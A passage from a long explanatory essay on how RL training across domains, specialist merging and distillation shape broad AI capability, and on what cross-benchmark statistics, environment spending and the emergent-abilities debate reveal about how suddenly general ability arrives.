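When RL in one domain barely improves performance in the others, a developer who wants a broad model has to train it in every domain. The developer can do a joint run, which updates a single model on a mix of problems from all the domains, or train copies of a model as specialists in different domains and then merge them into one generalist. The choice affects how much the domains interfere with each other. It also affects when breadth appears, because a merged model gains most of its breadth at the very end.

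### How specialists become one model

The merging method that takes the least compute is to combine the specialists' parameters, which requires no further training. If all the specialists started from the same model, each one is that model plus a list of changes, one per parameter. Suppose RL changed a certain parameter by +0.4, +0.2 and −0.1 in three of five specialists and left it alone in the other two. Plain averaging moves the parameter by +0.1. Task arithmetic adds up the changes and multiplies the total by a chosen factor, which gives +0.5 if the factor is 1. TIES-merging discards the smallest changes, checks whether the positive or the negative ones are larger in total, and averages only the changes with that sign, which gives +0.3.

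On-policy distillation trains a student model instead, usually another copy of the starting model. The student writes its own answer to a maths problem, and the maths specialist, acting as teacher, supplies the probabilities it would have given to every possible next token at each point in that answer. Training then reduces

sum over tokens of s × log(s / t)

where s is the student's probability for a token and t is the teacher's. The sum is zero when the two agree. If the student gives two tokens 50% each and the teacher gives them 90% and 10%, it is about 0.51. Coding problems go to the coding specialist in the same way, and so on for each domain. RL gives the model one reward for a whole answer, whereas distillation gives it a target at every token, so the student can learn quickly.

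### Similar scores for fewer GPU hours

*To Mix or To Merge* (February 2026) compares the two approaches on a model with 4 billion parameters. The researchers first fine-tuned the model on about 14 million examples, including maths, coding, science, chat and tool use. From the fine-tuned model, they trained five specialists with 400 steps of RL each, and one joint model with 1,000 steps on the five datasets combined. Programs checked the answers in every domain.

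| Test | Before RL | Specialist in that domain | Joint run | Specialists merged by distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contest maths, 2024 | 56.0 | 77.7 | 81.2 | 80.6 |
| Contest maths, 2025 | 51.3 | 70.4 | 73.4 | 74.5 |
| Coding, older set | 55.9 | 65.0 | 63.2 | 63.3 |
| Coding, newer set | 52.0 | 58.9 | 56.6 | 58.9 |
| Science, multiple choice | 42.7 | 53.8 | 53.6 | 55.2 |
| Very hard expert questions | 5.8 | 6.3 | 7.2 | 7.3 |
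| Following instructions, older test | 79.5 | 90.9 | 93.5 | 93.9 |
| Following instructions, newer test | 38.4 | 59.5 | 61.2 | 59.2 |
| Tool use | 50.1 | 59.1 | 60.7 | 61.4 |
| Average | 48.0 | 60.2 | 61.2 | 61.6 |

The joint model beat the relevant specialist on six of the nine tests and did worse on both coding tests. It took 10,051 GPU hours, 58.3% of the 17,230 that the specialists and the distillation took together. Much of that difference comes from the researchers' choice to give the five specialists 2,000 steps of RL in total and the joint model 1,000. They also merged specialists trained for only 200 steps each, so that both routes had 1,000 steps in total. The merged model averaged 57.0, about four points less than the joint one. Each domain got roughly the same amount of training by either route, so the domains seem to have helped each other in the joint run, although merging itself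 may have lost some of the specialists' ability.

Avoiding plain averaging mattered more than the choice among other merging methods. Plain averaging scored 53.7, probably because it keeps only a fifth of each specialist's changes. TIES-merging reached 61.0 with no further training, nearly as good as distillation.

RL in maths, coding, science or instruction following left the tool-use score about where it started, between 49.6 and 50.6. Yet the joint model did better at tool use than the tool-use specialist, despite having less practice at it. Tool-use problems made up about 12% of the combined data, so if the joint run drew on the datasets in proportion to their size, it had the equivalent of about 117 steps of tool use, against the specialist's 400. The researchers suggest that practice in the other domains involves no tool calls, so it can help only once the model is also learning to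 make them. If so, experiments that train on one domain at a time cannot detect this transfer. However, the joint model led by only 1.6 points, and each model had just one attempt per question.

The researchers also compared the joint model with the maths specialist on each of the 30 problems of the 2025 contest, with 64 attempts per problem. According to the paper's text, joint training helped on 16 problems, hurt on 11 and tied on 3, but the paper's table shows 12, 9 and 9. Many of these differences are only one or two attempts. Accuracy rose by more than ten percentage points on five problems and fell by more than ten on four. Four problems account for most of the total gain, including one that went from 5% to 55%.

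The clearest sign of interference was in the models' ability to check their own reasoning, which nobody had trained directly. The researchers showed each model its reasoning without the final answer and asked whether it was good enough to support a correct one. The model before RL scored 83.3, the distilled model 81.0 and the joint model 58.1. For instruction following, the joint model scored 27.5. Formatting may explain some of the drop, since the researchers counted any reply without a readable verdict as a rejection. Still, the distilled and joint models differed greatly in how well they checked their own work, despite having almost the same benchmark average.

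### Studies in which joint training did worse

In *CARE-RL*, Zhang, Wu and Lu (2026) found interference even between domains that *To Mix or To Merge* had trained together successfully. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 8,000 prompts each from maths, chat and instruction following. In each domain, the model trained on all three together scored 1.6 to 2.8 points lower than the specialist trained on that domain alone. The specialists also lost a little outside their own domains. The maths specialist, for example, dropped 0.9 points in chat and 1.1 in instruction following. The chat loss could be chance, since it is smaller than the 1.2-point standard deviation of the starting model's chat score.

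They also trained one model on the domains in succession. Instruction following rose from 28.7 to 38.6 in its own stage, then slipped to 36.9 after chat training and 36.7 after maths, losing about a fifth of the gain. Maths fell from 52.7 to 48.1 during the chat stage before its own training raised it to 62.3. Zhang and colleagues limited these declines by recording how each stage had changed the parameters. In later stages, they shrank the part of each update that opposed earlier changes and enlarged the part that reinforced them. This reduced the average drop in score on earlier domains from 1.5 points to 0.7.

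*Local Conflict, Targeted Repair* (Ding, Xiong and Yang, 2026) reports a similar decline in a reasoning model trained on coding, maths, question answering and creative writing, in that order. The maths score was 66.5 after the maths stage, 59.9 after question answering and 57.7 after creative writing. A short period of further training on maths alone then raised it to 66.0 and changed the other scores by less than a point. The model had evidently kept most of what it needed for maths, so a low score after training in other domains can be a poor guide to how quickly an ability can be recovered.

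The gradients of maths and question answering were almost perpendicular throughout a joint run, which by the usual measure means no conflict. Ding and colleagues explain the damage with the next term in the formula for how an update δ changes the maths loss:

change in loss ≈ g · δ + ½ δᵀHδ

Here g is the maths gradient and H measures how sharply the maths loss curves in each direction. After maths training g is small, so the first term may be negligible, but the second can still be large. A step of length 0.1 adds 0.005 to the loss in a direction where the curvature is 1, and 0.5 where it is 100. The researchers looked for parts of the network that both domains use and that question-answering training had pushed in a direction opposed to maths training. Undoing the changes in a selected tenth of the network recovered 57% of what had been lost in maths and lowered the question-answering score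 by only 0.1 points. At the end of maths training, the selected direction had at least four times the curvature of random ones, but its measured curvature was negative by the end of question-answering training, so the explanation is incomplete.

*One Step, One Lead* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, September 2026) reported that joint training of a 4-billion-parameter model produced worse results than separate training in maths, chat and instruction following, and by a smaller margin in coding. The paper attributes part of the interference to consecutive updates undoing each other. One update lowers the probability of some token in a maths answer, and the next, which serves other domains, raises it again. In small controlled runs, the amount of backtracking correlated with later damage to maths at 0.40, though with so few runs the true value could be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.69. The usual gradient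 measures correlated slightly negatively with that damage.

In a 30-billion-parameter model, joint training raised scores in maths from 53.1% to 56.3% and in chat from 63.9% to 69.0%, but lowered coding from 33.1% to 26.0%. When Lin and colleagues gave one domain extra weight in each update and penalised backtracking, coding rose to 45.3% on the same data. The coding loss therefore came from how the joint run was set up rather than from the four domains sharing a network.

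### Why the results differ

Three of the studies give scores for both specialists and joint models, which makes a rough comparison possible.

| Study | Domains | Model before RL | Joint score minus specialist's |
|---|---|---|---|
| *To Mix or To Merge* | Maths, coding, science, instructions, tool use | Fine-tuned on 14 million examples | −2.3 to +3.5 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Maths, chat, instructions | Released model | −2.8 to −1.6 |
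| Ding and colleagues | Maths, coding, question answering, creative writing | Released reasoning model | −4.1 to +0.7 |
| Lin and colleagues | Maths, coding, chat, instructions | Released model | Lower, without exact scores |

The disagreement is smaller than the papers' conclusions suggest. A difference of a few points in either direction is small compared with the gain from RL itself, which was often 10 to 25 points. Ding and colleagues also warn that their results come from single training runs.

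The studies' results may differ partly because they used different rewards. *To Mix or To Merge* rewarded only answers that a program can check, while the other three studies included chat or creative writing scored by another model. Such scores are less reliable and may reward habits that hurt performance in other domains, such as a conversational style in a maths solution. This can't be the whole explanation, because three-quarters of the drop in maths performance in Ding and colleagues' sequence came from question answering.

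The model's starting point before RL probably matters too. A model that has learned from millions of examples in each domain can already lay out an answer or call a tool, so RL has less to change. *To Mix or To Merge* acknowledges that this earlier training may have made training on one domain help the others more.

Zhang and colleagues also trained only a small set of added parameters and left the rest of the model fixed. This saves memory, but it may have left the domains competing for limited capacity, as in the narrow networks discussed earlier. Training in separate stages also let them use different settings for each domain. Maths had five times the learning rate of chat and twice the maximum answer length. A joint run has to use settings that work for every domain, and that compromise could explain part of what looks like interference between them. Separating these causes would require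 varying the rewards, the starting model and the settings one at a time, which none of the four studies did.

### What developers do

Developers have used both methods. According to *To Mix or To Merge*, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 came from mixed training, while the developers of GLM-4.5 and MiMo-V2-Flash trained on domains separately and merged the results. For DeepSeek-V4, whose larger version has 1.6 trillion parameters, DeepSeek switched entirely from the mixed RL stage used for DeepSeek-V3.2 to on-policy distillation (DeepSeek, 2026). It trained specialists in areas such as maths, coding, agent tasks and instruction following, then distilled more than ten teachers into one student.

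Motif Technologies' *Motif 3* (2026) describes a similar process for a model with 314 billion parameters. Six of its seven teachers learned through RL, and the seventh, for software engineering, learned from successful solutions. The RL tasks covered 13 domains, but the developer trained one teacher jointly on domains with similar tasks and rewards. For example, one teacher covered code and science, and another covered chat, instruction following and safety.

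The two companies give different reasons. DeepSeek says distillation largely avoids the loss of performance often seen in mixed RL or weight merging, but publishes no comparison to support this. Motif Technologies first gives practical reasons: some answers take far longer to check than others, and some rewards vary much more. One attempt at a terminal task could last an hour, and in a joint run this might delay fast maths problems. The company adds that mixing unrelated rewards links failures that would otherwise be separate. This concern is partly about interference and partly about being able to find and fix faults.

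Specialists can also be trained in parallel. In *To Mix or To Merge*, the longest specialist run took 6,404 GPU hours and distillation took another 1,452. If every run used the same number of GPUs and all five specialists trained at once, the merged model would be ready 22% sooner than the joint model, despite using far more compute in total. Separate teams can also work on their own specialists, choose the best version of each and replace one without retraining the others. DeepSeek says its training infrastructure, including its system for distilling many teachers, has made its releases substantially faster.

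A company with plenty of GPUs might therefore prefer specialists even if joint training caused no interference, so the shift to distillation is only weak evidence that domains harm each other in large models. Distillation's success also counts against limited capacity as an explanation of interference. The student has to hold every domain in one set of parameters, just as a jointly trained model does. When it comes close to all its teachers, the network evidently has enough capacity, and any shortfall in joint RL more likely comes from the training process.

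### Where distilled models fall short

A student that matches its teachers on familiar tasks may still lack broad ability. In *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation* (November 2026), Wang, Zhou and colleagues began with a small artificial case, a model with 100 million parameters pretrained on arithmetic problems of 2 to 10 steps. They then used RL to produce a teacher that could handle 11 to 14 steps. A student distilled from this teacher acquired 93–96% of its improvement on problems of 11 to 14 steps, but only 76–86% on problems of 15 to 17 steps, which neither model had practised.

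With an 8-billion-parameter model and real maths problems, distilled students reached 96–103% of their teachers' scores on the easier tests. On harder contest problems, they scored below their starting model. Students with two or three teachers lost an average of 11.2 points on these problems, compared with 15.7 for models trained by mixed RL. The grouping of tests somewhat exaggerates the contrast between easier and harder ones, because the researchers put a test in the easier group only if every teacher had kept at least 97% of the starting model's score on it. RL had therefore already lowered at least one teacher's score on each harder test. But the students still lost 3.0 points with a stronger 32-billion-parameter teacher that had not had this RL training.

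The researchers also tested tasks that combine two abilities. In one case, they trained a student by distilling coding from one teacher and long-document skills from another. The student improved on all three tests of the separate abilities, but on coding problems with very long inputs it did about as well as before and worse than either teacher. Across three such combinations, students scored 18–24% below the best teacher. This shows that two abilities added separately don't necessarily work together. It doesn't show that merging destroyed anything, because the teachers came from outside the student's own training and may already have been good at the combined task.

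Broader training data and more capable teachers together removed the losses on harder problems, so these losses are not inherent in distillation. Wang and colleagues also improved the student's scores on five of eight tests outside the training data by having it rehearse the starting model's behaviour during distillation.

### Breadth that arrives in one step

Developers can train specialist models separately and combine them late, so a released model can become much broader in one step without any jump in learning. In *To Mix or To Merge*, the student model's average score on nine tests rose from 48.0 to 61.6 during distillation, which used the last 8% of the GPU hours. Most of the learning had happened earlier, in five separate models. TIES-merging produced nearly the same rise with no additional training.

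Suppose a company trains ten specialists for six months, and each improves by two points a month in its own domain. If the company then distils them into one model, its next release is about 12 points better in all ten domains at once. To outsiders, this looks like the joint improvement that the argument for sudden generality predicts, although the domains need not share any skill and no model passed a threshold. Anyone inside the company who followed the specialists would have seen steady progress and could have predicted the result fairly well. In *To Mix or To Merge*, every score of the distilled model was within about four points of the relevant specialist's.

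Such a forecast would be less reliable for work that draws on several domains at once. A merged model may be good at programming and reading long documents, yet make little progress on a large codebase that requires both skills, as Wang and colleagues found. It may also need only a little more training on combined tasks to improve, much as a short refresh restored maths in Ding and colleagues' model. Scores on separate domains, even from before and after the merge, would not show which is the case.

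## Statistics across benchmarks: is there one general ability?

Developers usually announce a new model with a table of benchmark scores, and most of those scores rise together. When Google released Gemini 3, for example, its table showed record results on 19 varied benchmarks. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, an article by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, calls this statistically odd because the benchmarks are supposed to measure different things. One possible explanation is that all the scores depend on a single general ability. If so, an abrupt rise in that ability would raise competence in many domains at once. Methods from intelligence testing can measure how closely scores move together, but they can't identify the cause.

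### Turning three benchmarks into one number

Suppose researchers have tested many models on three benchmarks, in maths, coding and describing images. They first rescale each benchmark so that its scores have an average of 0 and a variance (a measure of spread) of 1. Principal component analysis then finds the weighted sum of the three scores that varies most between models:

component = w₁ × maths + w₂ × coding + w₃ × images

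The squares of the weights have to add up to 1, since otherwise larger weights would always give more variance. This sum is the first component, and its variance divided by 3 is its share of the total. The second component is the weighted sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first. The shares depend on how strongly the benchmarks correlate:

| Correlations between benchmarks | First component | Second | Third |
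|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 0.7 for every pair | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| 0.9 for maths and coding, 0.3 for images with either | 69% | 28% | 3% |

When every pair has a correlation of 0.7, the three weights are equal and the first component ranks models by their average score. In the last row, the first component still has only positive weights. The second has a weight of +0.93 on images and −0.26 on each of the others, so it picks out models that are unusually good or bad at images for their overall level. The second component must have weights of both signs whenever the first has only positive ones, so the negative weights don't mean that learning maths harms image skills.

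A dimension on which every test has a positive weight is called a general factor. Researchers often estimate it with factor analysis, a related method that sets aside whatever is peculiar to each test. If K benchmarks all have the same positive correlation r with each other, the first component's share is

(1 + (K − 1) × r) / K

This is close to r with dozens of benchmarks but considerably higher with three or four, so a large percentage from a small set is less impressive than it looks.

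### How Epoch's index joins benchmarks together

Component analysis needs a score for every model on every benchmark, and most of those scores don't exist. Old benchmarks become too easy for new models, and new ones are too hard for old models. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. They adapted a method from educational testing, where it allows comparisons between students who sat different exams. The expected score of a model on a benchmark is

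score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly the score changes on either side of that point.

Models tested on several benchmarks make it possible to compare models that have no benchmark in common. Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 0.1. Model X scores 50% on the old one, so its capability equals that benchmark's difficulty. Model Y scores 88% on the old benchmark, which puts it 20 points above X, and 27% on the new one, which puts the new benchmark's difficulty 10 points above Y's capability. If model Z scores 50% on the new benchmark, it must be 30 points more capable than X, even though X and Z were never tested on the same benchmark. The full calculation fits all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes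 together.

Epoch AI uses this approach for its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 41 benchmarks, according to its *Overview*. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that the current version produces a range of plausible values for each model instead of a single best fit. The index includes only models with at least four scores between 10% and 90%. Its units are arbitrary, so Epoch fixed Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

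The index's formula gives every model a single number, and would do so even if no general ability existed. How well that number predicts the scores is better evidence. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, it accounted for 81% of the variation on average. Some of the prediction errors followed a pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted at fixing real software, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On a test of recognising places from images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse.

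Epoch also calculates separate indices for maths, software and cybersecurity. A model with a maths index of 160 and a general index of 155 does as well at maths as a typical model with a general index of 160. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* warns that the method forces every domain index to rise at the same overall pace, so matching trends would not show that the domains are improving together.

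The ranking does not seem to depend much on Epoch's choice of benchmarks. *Messier* (2026), a collection of agent benchmark results, ranks 74 models in nearly the same order as the index. The rank correlation is 0.84, where 1 means the two rankings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated.

### One large component and a small one

In a separate comparison of individual benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two maths tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. So a model's maths score predicts its rank in coding almost as well as its rank on another maths test. But some pairs had as few as five models in common, so individual correlations are imprecise.

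In Epoch's component analysis, the first component accounted for about half the variance, less than the roughly three-quarters that the formula above gives for an average correlation of 0.73. The share was probably lower because the analysis used only benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores, which leaves out most old models. Epoch also estimated missing scores from those of the five most similar models, which may have strengthened existing patterns in the data.

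The second component was only borderline significant. It had positive weights on tests in which an agent does office work, operates a computer or runs a simulated factory, and negative weights on tests of video understanding, visual physics and very hard maths. Epoch called it "Claudiness" because the five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Claude, and the five that scored lowest were all from OpenAI.

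### The "deep" and "contingent" readings

Epoch offers two explanations for the large first component. In the "deep" reading, one underlying ability governs how well a model does at seemingly unrelated tasks, so a developer who raises it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" reading, models have many separate abilities that each take unrelated work to improve. Scores still rise together because customers want all of these abilities and developers invest in each one.

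Suppose a new training method adds ten points to a model's maths score. On a purely deep reading, it also improves forty other fields, including some the developer never considered. Competence would then rise suddenly across fields if the underlying ability jumped, but that ability could also rise steadily. On a purely contingent reading, the other forty fields don't improve until the developer completes forty more projects. A sudden broad rise would require many projects to finish together, as when a company merges specialist models just before a release. Fields that nobody funds would lag, and broad progress would slow if investment did.

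Both readings have precedents. AlphaGo was superhuman at Go and useless for anything else. Early large language models, which learned to predict ordinary web text, beat specialised systems at many language tasks. Epoch considers the second component slight evidence for the contingent reading, because Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents and its models at the time were not exceptional at advanced maths. This pattern is evidence about the limits of generalisation, but it is compatible with a large shared ability plus some specialisation.

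### Comparing models with people

Human test scores also correlate, which is the main reason psychologists speak of general intelligence. The average correlation between cognitive tests is about 0.45 to 0.50, and the general factor usually accounts for 40–50% of the variance. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) found stronger correlations among 12 tests taken by 591 language models. Every correlation was positive, the average was 0.73, and the general factor accounted for 66% of the variance.

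Part of the difference comes from how reliable the tests are. People get tired and distracted and can't answer ten thousand questions in a sitting, so chance affects their scores more. When Ilić and Gignac used only the six shortest tests, the average correlation fell to 0.63, which is still higher than the average in people.

Another reason is that the tests were alike. Nine of the 12 came from a single collection of multiple-choice exams, MMLU, and none tested spatial ability. Scores on three sets of knowledge questions correlated at 0.98 or 0.99, so the three sets were practically the same test. Ilić and Gignac acknowledge that this narrow range may have inflated the general factor. They also leave open whether the factor reflects intelligence or "achievement", meaning knowledge and skills acquired in training. This distinction is close to the one between generalising and packing.

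A later analysis, *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variance in the scores of 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks, and concluded that many of these benchmarks measure the same thing. The 66%, the 75% and Epoch's half come from different methods, tests and models, so they do not show a trend.

Model size could explain much of a general factor. In Ilić and Gignac's sample, the correlation between the factor and the number of parameters was 0.54. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analysed results from a public leaderboard of open models and concluded that the dominant factor was probably a proxy for size. The factor disappeared in a statistical model that treated size as a separate influence on several abilities.

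This is consistent with both the deep and contingent readings, because either would make size look like a general ability. A larger network may have a better version of a skill that every task uses, or it may simply have room for more separate skills, as in the theory of critical widths.

### Whether the general factor is weakening

If developers are specialising, the general factor should become less dominant over time. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, looked for this change in published scores on four benchmarks covering general knowledge, school maths, contest maths and programming.

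| Period | Models | Average correlation | First component's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

Krakauer's explanation is that laboratories first took the same approach, training ever larger models on more data, and then diverged as they adopted long chains of reasoning, tools and specialised training in coding.

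The last period has only four models, so the fall to 64% is suggestive at most. Krakauer's significance test shuffles each benchmark's scores among the models to see what chance alone would produce, but it doesn't work with so few models. With seven models, shuffled scores gave a first component of 64% or more about one time in 20, and with four they would do so more often. The 64% figure therefore doesn't establish that those four models had a general factor, or that one had weakened.

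The earlier fall, from 92% to 80%, is based on more models but has other possible causes. The second period lasted 13 months and the third only six. Over a longer period, newer models have more time to surpass older ones on every test, which raises the correlations. Krakauer treats this effect as negligible within each period, which is harder to justify for the longer one. Benchmarks also become worse at distinguishing models as scores approach the maximum. The small differences that remain are mostly noise, which lowers the correlations even if the models have not specialised.

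Krakauer also subtracted the first component from five benchmarks and found that the remainders were mostly negatively correlated, averaging −0.24. Krakauer interprets these correlations as trade-offs, in which models gain one skill at the expense of another. But the first component was almost a plain average of the five scores, so each model's remainders must add up to roughly zero, and a model that is above zero on some benchmarks has to be below it on others. With five benchmarks, this alone produces an average correlation of about −1/4.

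The two clearly positive correlations, between contest maths and expert science questions (+0.59) and between school maths and programming (+0.53), are more informative. They fit the idea that there are smaller groups of related skills beneath the general factor, though they come from only 19 models.

### Why correlation cannot establish transfer

Scores on two benchmarks can rise together for several reasons that involve no transfer between them. The most obvious is that newer models are better at nearly everything. Epoch's data on the length of tasks models can complete run from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and models that far apart rank the same way on almost any test. When Krakauer estimated this effect by removing a linear time trend from the five benchmarks, the first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%. Shared progress over time therefore inflated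 the general factor but did not account for most of it.

Removing the trend leaves other common causes in place. Models learn from overlapping collections of web text, so two developers who collect better text may improve in the same fields. Laboratories also know which benchmarks the public watches and train with them in mind. Epoch AI's *FAQ* acknowledges that this can make the index overestimate some models. The sample also excludes the clearest examples of narrow competence, since a program that only plays Go can't have four usable scores on the index's benchmarks.

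A simple calculation shows how a general factor can arise with no transfer at all. Take the earlier formula for a model's score in domain i,

sᵢ = dᵢ + t·g

and set t, the strength of transfer, to zero. Each score now comes only from training in its own domain. Suppose richer developers spend more on every domain, so that

dᵢ = b + eᵢ

where b is the effect of the developer's total budget and eᵢ is luck or special effort in that domain. The correlation between any two domains is then

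variance of b / (variance of b + variance of e)

If the variances are 73 and 27, the correlation is 0.73, the same as Epoch's median. The first component of forty such benchmarks would account for about 74% of the variance, even though training in one domain never helped another.

Strong transfer can also have no effect on the correlations between benchmarks. Suppose every developer trains on the same amount of code, and this adds 20 points to every model's maths score. The maths scores would correlate with other scores exactly as before, because correlations depend only on how models differ from one another. Transfer is the difference between a model and the same model without the extra training, so measuring it requires changing the training in one domain and testing another, as the reinforcement learning experiments did.

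### What developers pay for

Developers' purchases are a different kind of evidence. Many companies now buy RL environments, which are simulated settings where agents practise. One might be a copy of a spreadsheet program, with tasks such as building a table of revenue by region. Companies would have little reason to buy training material for each domain if training in a few reliably improved all the others.

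Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI laboratories and at startups that make these environments. Most put the price of a task between $200 and $2,000. A simple copy of a website costs about $20,000, and a faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack can cost about $300,000. Barber and Denain also cite a September 2025 news report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. At $200 to $2,000 per task, $1 billion would buy between 500,000 and 5 million tasks.

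RL environments first covered maths and coding, and office work such as filing expense reports and updating customer records is now a major area of growth. One founder said maths tasks are easy to create but transfer less well to other abilities. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, counted more than 35 companies selling environments, for uses including chip design, accounting and medical records. They believe bought environments contributed heavily to recent gains by two Chinese models, Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-4.6. They also believe advertised improvements in making slides and spreadsheets come directly from extra RL.

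Spending has probably grown since. According to *SemiAnalysis最新对谈* (Xu, 2026), a Chinese account of a discussion among analysts at the research firm SemiAnalysis, the large labs' data budgets would exceed $10 billion in 2026, and a single high-quality software task could cost more than $10,000.

These purchases are only moderate evidence for the contingent reading. Even a capable new employee has to learn a company's accounting software, so paying for practice doesn't imply that the learner lacks general ability. Customers may also need an agent to succeed 99% of the time, so a developer might pay heavily for the last few percentage points after transfer had supplied the rest. One researcher told Barber and Denain that good tasks should resemble each other and draw on common skills, which suggests that some buyers are counting on transfer.

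Spending on environments is also small compared with spending on computing. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You (2026) estimates that computing and infrastructure cost Anthropic almost $10 billion from July to September 2026, about ten times what the company had reportedly considered spending on environments in a year. Much of that computing is used to train and run models, and it could support either a shared ability or many separate ones.

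If breadth depends on these purchases, it should usually grow gradually, because people have to design and check the tasks. Barber and Denain's interviewees described quality control as the main bottleneck, which automation could ease. Kourabi and Patel describe SWE-rebench, a process that automatically produced 21,336 usable coding tasks from 450,000 proposed changes to public software. If AI systems could do the same for law, medicine and office work, broad competence might arrive quickly even without transfer.

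## How steadily broad ability has arrived, and how much warning that gives

Transfer and bought training data could each make models broadly competent, slowly or quickly, so the record of released models is more direct evidence about the pace. Scores on single tasks have often jumped, while measures that combine many tasks have risen fairly steadily. A steady rise can still leave little time to respond if it is fast or if people outside the laboratories learn of it late.

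### The dispute over emergent abilities

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) defined an emergent ability as one that smaller models lack and larger models have. On a set of arithmetic problems that included three-digit addition, versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, when accuracy began to climb sharply. Google's LaMDA models showed the same pattern, but accuracy began to rise at 68 billion parameters. Wei and colleagues argued that nobody could have predicted such abilities by extrapolating from smaller models.

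Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that most of the jumps came from the scoring. More than 92% of the abilities that others had called emergent on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, appeared under just two scoring rules, neither of which gives credit for a nearly right answer. When the researchers gave GPT-3 models partial credit on arithmetic, performance improved smoothly with size. They also made ordinary image-recognition networks appear to gain abilities suddenly by choosing a strict enough score.

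Later work shows that strict scoring explains many jumps but not all of them. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, used smooth scores as well as strict ones. On some tasks, including school maths and exam questions, models still scored no better than chance until their pretraining loss fell below a certain value. Ma and Narayanan's networks, which had to add a pictured digit to a spoken one, also stayed at chance when the researchers measured loss.

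Some jumps in ability are predictable. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned small models on a task that the models could not yet do from a prompt. Fine-tuned models began to succeed at smaller sizes than prompted ones, which let the researchers estimate when prompted models would begin to succeed. In some cases, they could make this estimate using models trained with a quarter of the compute that prompted models would need. If a developer's training compute grows fourfold a year, that would give about a year's notice.

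### A job of twenty steps

Smooth progress on each step of a job can look abrupt to someone who needs the whole job done, as in the earlier ten-step example. The table shows this effect for a job of 20 independent steps, where any mistake ruins the result.

| Success on each step | Success on the 20-step job | Number of steps at which success is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1% | 3 |
| 90% | 12% | 7 |
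| 95% | 36% | 14 |
| 98% | 67% | 34 |
| 99% | 82% | 69 |

An employer would probably find a model that succeeds at 90% of steps useless for this job, but might start to rely on one that succeeds at 98%. The last column shows that halving the error rate roughly doubles the length of job a model can manage. If errors per step halve at regular intervals, that length grows exponentially.

Real work differs from this example because an agent can notice and fix its mistakes, and because failures tend to be concentrated in particular tasks. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, gives some evidence of the second point. METR tests a model six times on each task. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If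 every attempt were an independent coin toss, all six would have the same result on only about 3% of tasks. Many of the failures therefore seem to come from something the model cannot do at all, which greater reliability on the other steps would not fix.

### The record of the capabilities index

The Epoch Capabilities Index, described earlier, is a public record of broad ability over time. In a September 2026 data insight, Epoch AI estimated that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. *The Epoch Brief* of November 11, 2026 reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had set a new record of 174, up from the 169 set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

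AI Impacts' yardstick converts this rise into time. Five points at 14 points a year is 5/14 of a year, or about 4.3 months of progress. Some of that rise was due anyway, since time had passed since the previous record:

surprise = 4.3 months − months since the previous record

If GPT-6 Astra's record had stood for two months, Fable 5.2 would have arrived 2.3 months early. It could have been at most 4.3 months early, provided that the old record was on trend. By comparison, the 2007 jump in chess programs was worth more than five years of progress. Within about a week of Fable 5.2's record, Epoch found that another OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra, had roughly tied it. If one company had just found a missing ingredient of general intelligence, another would be unlikely to reach the same level at almost the same time.

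According to Epoch AI, when the index was new, a five-point gain corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon, which measures the length of task a model can complete. At that rate, a gain of 14 points a year means that the length of task grows about sevenfold a year, so linear growth on the index corresponds to exponential growth in the time horizon.

The article *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* makes this observation too and concludes that neither curve measures ability itself. People design benchmarks to separate current models from slightly better ones, so the benchmarks change as the models do. If progress slowed while each new benchmark covered a narrower range of ability than the last, models would still climb from low scores to high ones on each benchmark, and the slowdown could be hard to see. The index's formula can distinguish such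 a slowdown from steady progress only under the assumption that scores on every benchmark follow the same S-shaped curve as ability rises, which is doubtful according to the article.

This weakens the evidence for gradual progress. The index ranks models sensibly and can show whether a new model is far ahead of its recent predecessors, but the gap between 160 and 170 may be larger or smaller, in ways that matter to users, than the gap between 130 and 140.

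### Detecting an acceleration

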